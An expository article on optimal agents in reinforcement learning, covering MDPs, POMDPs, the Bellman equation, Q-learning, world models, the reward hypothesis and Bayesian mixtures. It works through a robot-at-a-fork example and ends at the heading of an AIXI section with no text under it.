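# Optimal agents in unknown environments, and world models used in place of the environment

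## Agents, environments and expected discounted reward

An agent is a system that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever receives those actions and returns their results. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent, and a warehouse robot's is the warehouse. Reinforcement learning studies how agents improve by trial and error. Researchers in the field assign each result a number, called the reward, and commonly call an agent optimal when no other way of acting would collect more reward on average over the long run. Computing the optimal way to act requires knowing how the environment responds to every action, and agents seldom know this outside board games. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, in which the agent consults a world model, a predictor that stands in for the environment.

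### The loop

At each step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then returns the next state $s_{t+1}$ and a reward, and the agent acts again.

The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of choice. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. By that rule, a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment. So does the calculation of the reward, even if it happens inside the robot, because the reward defines the task, which the agent must not be free to change.

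The usual mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, and a discount factor. The transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, also called the environment's dynamics, are the probabilities that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each next state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the later they come.

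Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with some fixed probability and low otherwise. A search on a low battery may drain it, and then someone has to rescue the robot. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 for a rescue.

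"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. The textbook chapter treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that still matters. This requirement is easy to violate. For example, one frame of a video game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Leike (2016) notes in the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that most Atari games become MDPs when four successive frames are treated as one observation.

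### Policies and value

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action, based on the current state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin in both states. Together, the policy and the dynamics determine the probability of every possible sequence of events. To calculate it, multiply the policy's probability for each action by the environment's probability for the state that follows, and then multiply the results across all steps.

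The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average over all those courses of events. With a constant discount factor, and with $\mu$ standing for the true environment, the definition that Xing and colleagues use becomes

$$V_{\pi,\mu}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r(s_k) \;\middle|\; s_t\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r(s_k)$ is the reward for the state at step $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Suppose the current state has reward 0, the next three states have rewards 2, 0 and 5, and all later rewards are 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted sum is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 0 + 0.729 \times 5 = 5.445$. The reward of 5 is discounted by more than a quarter because it arrives at the third step. If the sequence of states is random, $\mathbb{E}$ averages these sums over all possible sequences, weighting each by its probability.

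As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, discounting keeps the total reward finite when the interaction never ends, provided the rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, and it favours policies that reach their goals sooner. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops after any given step, so $\gamma = 0.9$ suits an agent that expects to last about ten steps. The weight on later rewards falls gradually, and by Leike's measure of an agent's effective horizon, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight at $\gamma = 0.9$.

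Some theorists replace the powers of $\gamma$ with a more general sequence of weights, which must satisfy some condition to keep every value finite. Leike requires the weights to have a finite sum, which is enough when rewards are bounded. Xing and colleagues require only that the weights fall to zero. This is not quite enough, because a constant positive reward adds up to infinity under the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

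### A road and a bridge

Suppose a robot at a fork can follow a road or try a bridge. If it follows the road, it always receives a reward of 6 at the next step. If it tries the bridge, the bridge holds with probability $p$ and the robot receives a reward of 10 at the next step. Otherwise, it falls into a ditch, which in an MDP is a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward. The robot receives no reward at the fork, and the task ends once it receives the 6 or the 10.

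With $\gamma = 0.9$ the two choices have the values

$$\text{road: } 0.9 \times 6 = 5.4, \qquad \text{bridge: } 0.9 \times \big(10p + 0 \times (1-p)\big) = 9p.$$

The two values are equal when $9p = 5.4$, or $p = 0.6$. If the bridge holds eight times in ten, crossing is worth 7.2 and the robot should cross. If it holds half the time, crossing is worth 4.5 and the road is better. If the robot tosses a coin at the fork, its policy's value is the average of the two, which is never higher than the better one.

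Textbooks differ on when discounting starts, which changes these figures. In the formula above, the reward comes with the state the robot reaches, so a reward at the next step is discounted once. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* leaves the next reward undiscounted and discounts only the rewards after it, which makes the road worth 6 and the bridge $10p$. Both values grow by the same factor, so the choice still switches at $p = 0.6$.

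### Hidden states and long histories

In an MDP the agent sees the state it is in, but often an agent cannot. For example, a robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and it may see the same view of a door from a dozen places that each call for a different action. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment still moves from state to state as in an MDP, but the agent receives only an observation $o$, whose probability depends on the hidden state.

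What the agent can keep is a belief state, its internal estimate of the world's state, built from its observations. In the exact version this is a probability for every possible state given everything seen and done so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} p(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum gives the probability of each next state, based on the old belief and the dynamics. The factor in front then weights each probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and rescaling makes the results add up to 1.

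The fork shows the effect of a single observation. Suppose the bridge is equally likely to be sound, in which case it will hold, or rotten, in which case it will break. When the robot arrives, it gets one reading from a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the reading is "sound", the robot's belief that the bridge is sound rises from 0.5 to $0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8$, and crossing is worth 7.2. If the reading is "rotten", the belief falls to 0.2, crossing is worth 1.8, and the robot should take the road. Without the sensor, the robot would also take the road, because crossing at even odds is worth only 4.5.

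Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques from operations research to the problem of choosing optimal actions under partial observability. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) cites them for the property that the belief state keeps everything in the history that bears on the best action. One can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP and plan in that. The exact belief update is infeasible when there are very many states or the states are continuous, so practical agents approximate it. Xing and colleagues use "belief state" for one such approximation, an internal representation that an encoder derives from the agent's sensory input and that need not be a probability distribution.

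An environment can also be defined without states. In Leike's general setting, it is a function that takes the history of actions, observations and rewards, together with the current action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. A policy maps histories to actions, and its value is the expected discounted reward from the present history onward. MDPs are the special case in which the probabilities depend only on the last observation and the current action. A POMDP with infinitely many states can reproduce any such environment, because the history can serve as the state.

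This generality makes learning harder. In a small MDP, an agent can return to a state, try a different action and compare the results, but a complete history never recurs. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that real life doesn't repeat either. A reader, for example, can never return to the state they were in before reading a given sentence. The paper's main objection is to the assumptions that usually come with MDPs, above all that the agent can revisit states or start over, and less to the MDP itself. Bowling and Elelimy would also give up the optimal policy as the goal and judge an agent by how well it responds to the situations it meets. That is a minority position, though the point about revisiting states is hard to dispute for a robot that can get stuck.

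### World models, and learning with or without one

A world model predicts what follows from an action, and an agent can query it instead of the environment. Xing and colleagues' version takes a belief state and a proposed action and gives probabilities for the next belief state. The agent can feed the prediction back in with another proposed action, and so predict the results of a series of actions without taking any of them. Formally, a world model is the same kind of object as an environment. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness and colleagues, 2010) uses a single definition for the true environment and the agent's model of it. For the robot at the fork, the uncertain part of the world model is one number, an estimate of $p$.

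The term "world model" is used widely and inconsistently. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Definitions differ mainly on the role of actions. Programs that generate convincing video are often called world models, but *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) excludes those that produce only plausible pictures, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats pictures as optional. The fork example supports both papers, because video of a robot crossing a bridge, however convincing, helps in choosing a route only if the video changes when the robot turns the other way and the bridge breaks in about the right share of the clips.

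*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which an agent or an engineer can run forward step by step, from implicit ones, which are regularities that a trained network has learned without having a separate component for prediction. The definition above fits explicit models. It is harder to decide whether implicit ones count as world models, because one has to show that the regularities are there and that the agent uses them.

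Model-based learning builds an explicit predictor of the environment, and model-free learning does not. Suppose the robot gets many trials, each starting at the fork. A model-free robot can keep a running average of the discounted reward that followed each choice. The averages approach 5.4 and $9p$, and the robot picks the choice with the larger average without representing that the bridge can hold or break. A model-based robot estimates $p$ as the fraction of attempted crossings in which the bridge held, then uses that estimate to compute the values of the choices.

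The two robots end up making the same choice until the task changes. If the reward beyond the bridge drops from 10 to 7 and the robot learns of it, the model-based robot recalculates and finds that the bridge must now hold at least six times in seven to be worth crossing. The model-free robot has only an average that mixes the old reward with the odds, so it must collect new experience. Oh argues that world models in general have this advantage because knowledge of the dynamics carries over from one goal to the next. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) instead stress that every real trial wears out a robot's joints, while sampling from a learned model takes few resources. In practice, an agent typically keeps improving its model while using it to decide what to try next.

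### Three separate questions

Three questions about optimal agents are easily confused: which policy is best, how an agent could find it, and what the agent must know to find it. At the fork, the best policy depends only on $p$. It is to cross if $p$ is above 0.6 and take the road if $p$ is below 0.6, whether or not the robot knows anything about $p$.

An agent can find the policy by computation or through experience, but may fail even with complete knowledge of the environment. Sutton and Barto give the example of Rubik's cube, which a person may be unable to solve despite understanding perfectly how it works. The computation at the fork is trivial, and a robot that cannot do it can use trial and error instead, if ending up in the ditch is an acceptable risk.

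The robot needs to know only whether $p$ is above or below 0.6, not its exact value, and a model-free robot can choose correctly without estimating $p$ at all. If the reward beyond the bridge could take any value, however, the threshold would change with it, and a robot that chose correctly for every reward would be acting as if it knew $p$ itself.

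## The optimal policy when the dynamics are known

At the fork, a robot that knows the bridge's odds has one comparison to make. Most problems involve many decisions, each of which changes what the agent faces next. Xing and colleagues cover the general case by starting from the probability of a whole trajectory, meaning a sequence of actions and resulting states:

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p_\mu(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \;\times\; \pi(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\; p_\mu(s_{t+2} \mid s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \;\times\; \cdots$$

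The agent supplies the factors $\pi$, and the environment, which they call the universe, supplies the factors $p_\mu$. The value $V_{\pi,\mu}$ is the average discounted reward under these probabilities, and the optimal agent in universe $\mu$ is the policy with the highest value:

$$\pi^*_\mu := \arg\max_{\pi} V_{\pi,\mu}.$$

This definition doesn't specify a starting state, and it doesn't need to in a finite MDP with a constant discount factor. Dynamic programming theory guarantees that at least one policy is best from every state and depends only on the current state, as Watkins and Dayan (1992) point out in *Q-Learning*. Several policies may tie, as the road and the bridge do at $p = 0.6$.

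### The Bellman equation

Comparing policies one by one is impractical even in small problems. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{20}$, or more than a trillion, ways to assign an action to each state. Richard Bellman found a shortcut in the 1950s.

Take the sum that defines value and split off the reward for the present state. What remains is the same kind of sum, started one step later and multiplied by $\gamma$. So for any policy,

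$$V_{\pi,\mu}(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p_\mu(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{\pi,\mu}(s').$$

Now suppose the agent will act optimally from the next step on, and write $V^*$ for the value of doing so. Reaching $s'$ is then worth $V^*(s')$ however the agent got there, because in an MDP the past has no further bearing on the future. Only the present action is left to choose, and an average over actions can never exceed the best of them. This gives the Bellman optimality equation:

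$$V^*(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} p_\mu(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s').$$

An optimal policy takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. The transition probabilities enter the equation only as weights on the values of the possible next states. The calculation uses them for every action, including those the optimal policy never takes, because an action can be ruled out only once its value is known. At the fork, the equation reduces to $V^* = 0.9 \max(6,\, 10p)$.

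The unknown $V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation. One way to solve for it is to guess a value for every state, compute the right-hand side from those guesses, use the results as the new guesses, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the error falls below one per cent of its original size within 44 rounds.

### Fixed plans and policies that react

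Substituting the Bellman equation into itself shows how an optimal agent plans over several steps. The agent maximises over its first action, averages over the states that may follow, maximises over the second action in each of those states, and so on. Marcus Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* uses the same alternation to define its ideal agent, AIμ. This agent knows the environment $\mu$, whose responses may depend on the whole history, and no other policy has a higher expected reward in $\mu$.

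Xing and colleagues give a different rule, which they say follows from their definition by a simple derivation. With a constant discount factor, it tells the agent to choose

$$\arg\max_{a_{t:T-1}} \sum_{s_{t+1:T}} \left( \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r(s_k) + \gamma^{T-t}\, V_{\pi,\mu}(s_T) \right) \prod_{i=t}^{T-1} p_\mu(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i).$$

(Their version uses general weights and also discounts the final value twice, a mistake that is easy to fix.) Here a single maximum is taken outside all the sums, so the agent picks the whole sequence of actions $a_t, \dots, a_{T-1}$ before it sees any of the states those actions lead to.

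This can give the wrong answer. Suppose a robot can choose a safe option with a reward of 0.6 or take a shortcut with two lanes. Exactly one lane is open, each is equally likely to be the open one, and the robot sees which it is when it arrives. The reward is 1 for driving into the open lane and 0 for driving into the blocked one. All rewards arrive at the same time, so discounting makes no difference.

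| Plan | Left lane open | Right lane open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gamble, then go left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gamble, then go right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gamble, then take the open lane | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is a policy but not a fixed sequence, so the rule leaves it out of the comparison. The best fixed sequence that gambles is worth 0.5, and the robot plays safe and gets 0.6 where it could have had 1. The definition $\pi^*_\mu$ is sound, since it ranges over policies. The error comes in the derivation, which moves a maximum past an average. Choosing one action for all cases can never beat choosing the best action in each case:

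$$\max_a \sum_{s} p(s)\, Q(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_{s} p(s) \max_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the worth of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

In a deterministic environment the two sides agree, because each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sequence of states and the agent can write its responses down in advance. The rule is also exact when it looks only one step ahead and uses $V^*$ as the final value, because it is then the Bellman equation. Both lanes of the shortcut would have the value 1, and the robot would gamble. However, the robot must already have $V^*$, which is most of what planning is meant to find.

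Engineers call this rule open-loop planning or model predictive control. In practice, an agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the new state, and plans again. Xing and colleagues contrast their approach with model predictive control, but their formula is essentially the one *Reinforcement Learning* gives for model predictive control. Murphy's survey has a similar example to the one above, where fixed plans are worth 15 or 20 and a reactive policy is worth 30.

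Replanning helps once the agent is under way, but it doesn't help the robot here. The robot first compares 0.6 for the safe option with 0.5 for the lanes, so it chooses the safe option and never reaches the lanes, where a second look would have helped. *Planning for robotic exploration based on forward simulation* (2015) cites a theorem that replanning does at least as well as carrying out the best fixed sequence. It also bounds the loss against an optimal policy, but the bound is the gap between getting the best and the worst possible reward at every step, which holds for any two policies.

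Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, used a small maze to test whether planners do better when later actions can depend on later states. An agent could take a safe ending worth 0.33 or try for a goal worth 1. The goal was in one of two places, and ending at the wrong one carried a penalty of 1. Visiting a cue revealed the right place but also moved the agent to a random position, so its best next move depended on where it landed. All the planners replanned at every step. One that scored fixed three-step sequences reached the goal in 12 of 100 episodes, and one that let later actions depend on later states reached it in 95. In another pair of planners with the same objective and replanning, removing that dependence cut the successes from 98 to 1. Nuijten and de Vries built the maze to separate these methods, so the gap on ordinary tasks may be much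 smaller. *Open Loop Execution of Tree-Search Algorithms, extended version* (2018) accepts that replanning with fixed sequences is suboptimal in theory but defends it as competitive in practice, with fewer samples. That seems right for a robot arm whose motors execute commands almost exactly. Replanning with fixed sequences is riskiest when an early action is worth taking only because the agent can respond to what it finds.

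### Not knowing the state and not knowing the dynamics

Xing and colleagues note that their rule requires knowing the true state of the world, which agents rarely do outside games such as Go and chess. They introduce the world model at this point, to predict how the universe responds. This conflates not knowing what state the agent is in with not knowing what its actions do.

An agent can be uncertain about the state but not the dynamics, or the reverse. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) mentions the game of Battleship, in which a player knows the rules perfectly and lacks only the positions of the opponent's ships. A robot under an overhead camera may know exactly where it is but not how far its wheels will slip on a newly waxed floor.

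Hidden states and unknown dynamics also call for different remedies. When the state is hidden, the agent can keep a belief state and plan over beliefs, which is optimal if it knows the dynamics and the reliability of its sensors. An agent that doesn't know the dynamics has to learn a model or a policy. It also cannot keep an exact belief about a hidden state, because the exact belief update uses the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that one can formally treat the unknown dynamics as a hidden part of the state that never changes. At the fork, the robot would then hold beliefs about $p$. This approach needs a prior over the possible dynamics, and the resulting agent is optimal only relative to that prior.

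### Optimal behaviour without the transition probabilities

An agent needs to know the dynamics to compute $\pi^*_\mu$ before it acts. It can also learn $\pi^*_\mu$ from experience without knowing them, as the model-free robot does at the fork by averaging its rewards. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, extends this approach to problems with many steps.

The agent keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. The number estimates the discounted reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. (Watkins and Dayan leave the reward for the present action undiscounted, so the road is worth 6 and the bridge $10p$.) After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent changes one entry:

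$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_b Q(s', b) \right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the new result. The bracket is a single sample of the quantity that the Bellman equation averages using the transition probabilities. The environment produces each next state with those same probabilities, so averaging over many tries weights each next state correctly.

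Suppose the entry for the bridge starts at 0, the robot uses learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and its first four crossings hold, break, hold and hold. The entry becomes 5, then 3.3, then 5, then 6. If the rates keep shrinking this way, the entry approaches $10p$, and the robot compares it with 6 for the road.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the true optimal values with probability 1 if the problem is finite, the rewards are bounded, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity, so that the agent can always correct a bad start, while their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the effect of noise shrinks to zero. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets both conditions.

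The Q-learning convergence theorem has a strong condition, which is that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. A robot that falls into the ditch and can't get out tries the crossing only once, so the theorem applies to the fork only if someone keeps putting the robot back there. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that the condition is strong but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker ones. The theorem also requires a table with a separate value for each state and action, and Q-learning may fail to converge if the values are stored in other ways.

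Q-learning does not store a model of the dynamics. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, its table has 10,000 entries, whereas the dynamics would need about 10 million probabilities. The convergence proof does construct a model, however. It treats past episodes as a deck of cards and defines an artificial MDP in which the agent draws from the deck. The current table is exactly optimal for that MDP, whose probabilities approach the true ones as the deck grows. Watkins and Dayan add that an agent that replayed its old episodes endlessly would arrive at the same policy as one that estimated a model from them and planned in it. They describe a continuum between the two approaches.

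Learning without a model can require more data. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that for finite MDPs, model-based methods achieve the best possible accuracy for a given amount of data, even when data are very scarce. Standard Q-learning uses less memory but is less accurate than this in some settings. It is still unknown whether another model-free method could match model-based methods in every setting while using less memory.

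The dynamics are therefore unnecessary for optimal behaviour in one sense but useful in several others. Whether the finished policy encodes them is a separate question. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that it does for agents that can reach a wide enough range of goals.

### The cost of exact planning

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the problem of maximising reward formally solved once $\mu$ is known. It lists two remaining problems, the unknown $\mu$ and the computation.

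Planning in a fully observed MDP takes on the order of $K^4$ operations if the numbers of states, actions and time steps are all at most $K$, as Dobson and colleagues note. At each time step, the planner runs through every state, every action and every possible next state. This is manageable when $K$ is small, but $K$ can be very large. A warehouse described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states, and each further fact doubles the number. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reviews results for problems stated compactly in terms of such facts, where even deterministic planning is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and computer scientists generally expect them to take exponential time in the worst case. No program computes the optimal policy for chess or Go by going through every position, even though both games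 have simple, fully known rules.

Hidden states make planning much harder. An agent with 10 actions and 10 possible observations faces $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, possible histories after ten steps, and its best action may depend on any part of its history. Planning over beliefs avoids listing the histories, but the number of points in a sufficiently fine grid of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states. Exact planning in a POMDP over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard even when the problem lists every state explicitly. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* reports that finding an optimal policy over an infinite horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. If rewards are discounted, however, a long finite plan comes close to optimal because distant rewards hardly count.

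Approximation over a finite horizon is also hard in general, but it becomes easier when the observations are informative enough. Dobson and colleagues assume that a decoder, given one observation, guesses the current state correctly with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state. If $\rho$ is one half, the chance that ten successive guesses are all wrong is below one in a thousand. If the planner knew that a guess was correct, it could ignore everything before it. It doesn't know which guesses are correct, so it keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct one, along with the recent history. For any fixed $\rho$, this method finds a policy within a chosen error of the optimum in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do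 substantially better on all such problems.

### What the definition assumes about goals

Calling the policy with the highest expected reward "optimal" assumes that a reward can express what one wants. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, it always can, since all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries over histories. Four of their conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theory of rational choice:

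- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the goal ranks one above the other or ranks them equal.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

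These four make it possible to score every history with a number and rank lotteries by their average score. The reward for a step could then be the change in score, but computing it might take the agent's entire past. Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. If the same step $t$ comes before history A and before history B, the strength of the preference between them must shrink by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on that step. They prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when some reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ give each history a score $u$ with

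$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ in front. The discount here may vary from step to step, so the constant $\gamma$ in the usual definition of value is a further restriction. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a compatible result. A plain sum of rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity condition, and otherwise the agent needs a multiplier as well as a reward.

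Some reasonable-sounding goals violate these conditions. Suppose a courier robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its expected number of collisions at or below 0.1. A fast route delivers 10 parcels with 0.2 expected collisions, and a slow route delivers 5 with none. The fast route exceeds the limit, so the slow one is better. But if a coin toss decides whether the robot goes out at all, the fast route averages 5 parcels and 0.1 collisions, which is within the limit, while the slow one averages 2.5 parcels. The fast route is now better, which violates independence, so no single reward captures this goal. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

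Aversion to risk causes a different problem, because the best action can depend on past rewards that the present state need not record. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a further 0 and 1, and wants a total that varies as little as possible. It should choose whichever it didn't get before, so that the total is always 1. Adding the past reward to the state solves the problem in this case. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses a restriction that adding information to the state cannot remove. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale, so it cannot express a goal under which two outcomes are not comparable. Some philosophers think justice and mercy are incomparable in this way.

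The reward hypothesis was meant to cover the goals people have, including any that violate independence. One could object that such goals are confused and that the designer of the courier robot should assign a penalty to collisions. That is good advice for many engineering tasks, but it is about which goals people should have.

### One environment or all of them

The formula for $\pi^*_\mu$ gives the best policy for one environment, and the best policies for different environments can conflict. The robot should cross when $p = 0.8$ and take the road when $p = 0.5$. If the two forks look the same and the robot gets one attempt, no policy is optimal at both. The formula therefore doesn't define the optimal agent as Xing and colleagues describe it just beforehand, as the one that best achieves its goals "across all environments".

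The conflict is quite general. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider all possible dynamics for a given number of states and actions, with a fixed reward for each state and not all rewards equal. They prove that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is uniquely optimal in an equal share of these environments. If one policy is uniquely optimal in an environment, then swapping the effects of the two actions wherever a second policy would act differently makes the second policy uniquely optimal instead. This swap pairs the environments one-to-one and preserves volume, so each policy is optimal in the same share of them.

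If "across all environments" means that the agent follows $\pi^*_\mu$ in whichever environment $\mu$ it is in, then the agent must know or learn $\mu$, and learning it can reduce reward or leave the agent stuck in a bad state. If it means one policy with the highest average value over all environments, someone has to decide how much weight each environment gets.

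## Optimality averaged over possible environments

At the fork, the road is worth 5.4. Crossing the bridge is worth 7.2 at $p = 0.8$, where it is the best choice, but only 2.7 at $p = 0.3$, where the road is best. Conflicts like this are normal in decision theory. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) quotes a 1967 textbook in which Ferguson called situations with a best rule "rare and uninteresting". Theorists therefore use several ways to combine a policy's values in different environments.

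### Averages, regrets and dominated policies

The Bayesian approach gives each environment a weight, its prior probability, and picks the policy with the highest weighted average value. With equal weights on the two bridges, crossing averages 4.95, which is worse than taking the road. With weight 0.7 on the stronger bridge and 0.3 on the weaker one, crossing averages 5.85, which is better than taking the road. The choice switches when the stronger bridge has weight 0.6, so two designers who disagree only about the weights can build robots that behave differently.

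One can avoid weighting the environments by choosing the policy whose largest regret across them is smallest. A policy's regret in an environment is how much less value it gets than the best policy for that environment.

| Policy | Value at $p = 0.8$ | Value at $p = 0.3$ | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
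| Bridge | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.95 | 5.85 | 2.7 |
| Cross with probability 0.4 | 6.12 | 4.32 | 5.22 | 5.58 | 1.08 |

By this standard, the robot should randomise, crossing the bridge with probability 0.4. No weighting of the environments makes that policy the only optimal one, because its average always lies between the averages for taking the road and crossing the bridge.

Worst-case regret still depends on which environments are on the list. If the robot's list also includes a bridge that never holds, the best probability of crossing drops to 0.25. When the list is very long, worst-case regret gives hardly any guidance. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a case in which one of two actions leads to the maximum reward forever, the other leads to the minimum forever, and the agent does not know which is which. The best it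 can do is toss a coin. If there are a hundred doors and only one is good, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 99 per cent of the maximum.

Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Suppose the fork also has a lay-by where the robot can collect a reward of 5, worth 4.5 after discounting. Taking the road is worth more at both values of $p$, so stopping at the lay-by is not Pareto optimal. All three policies in the table are Pareto optimal. Dominitz and Manski report a near-consensus that a decision maker should discard dominated options like the lay-by, but add that there is no uniquely optimal way to choose among the rest.

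### The Bayesian mixture

Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, applies the Bayesian average to any finite or countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments, whose responses may depend on the whole history. The true environment $\mu$ must belong to the class, but the agent needn't know which member it is. Each environment $\nu$ has a weight $w_\nu$ above zero, and the weights add up to 1. The Bayesian mixture $\xi$ is the weighted average of all these environments:

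$$\xi(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}).$$

Here $a_{1:m}$ are the agent's first $m$ actions, and $e_{1:m}$ are the observations and rewards that come back.

The mixture is itself an environment, so every policy has a value in it, and that value is the weighted sum of the policy's values in the separate environments:

$$V_{\pi,\xi} = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V_{\pi,\nu}.$$

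This is because a value is the sum, over every possible course of events, of its total reward times its probability. In $\xi$, each probability is a weighted sum with one term per environment, so a policy's value in $\xi$ is the same weighted sum of its values in the individual environments. At the fork with equal weights, $\xi$ is a bridge that holds with probability 0.55, so crossing it has value $9 \times 0.55 = 4.95$, which is the average of 7.2 and 2.7. Finding the policy with the best average over many environments is therefore the same problem as finding the best policy in one known environment, $\xi$.

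The mixture differs from an ordinary bridge with $p = 0.55$ once the robot makes more than one trip. Suppose someone lifts the robot out whenever it falls into the ditch. After each crossing, the robot updates the weights by Bayes' rule. One successful crossing raises the weight on the stronger bridge from 0.5 to 0.73, and the chance that the next crossing succeeds from 0.55 to 0.66. The probabilities in $\xi$ depend on the past, so a mixture of MDPs is generally not an MDP.

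To choose an action, the agent uses the same rule as AIμ, Hutter's agent that knows the true environment, but with $\xi$ in place of $\mu$. With $h$ for the history so far and $m$ for the last step of the agent's life, this expectimax rule is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \cdots + r_m)\; \xi(e_{t:m} \mid h, a_{t:m}).$$

Because later actions can depend on earlier responses, the calculation includes the benefit of what the agent will learn. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and there is no discounting between trips. With two trips to make, it should take the road both times, for a total of 10.8, because trying the bridge first and then choosing by the updated weights gives only 10.67. With three trips, trying the bridge first gives 16.52, compared with 16.2 for taking the road every time. A robot that planned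 with a fixed $p = 0.55$ would always take the road, however many trips it had to make.

### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

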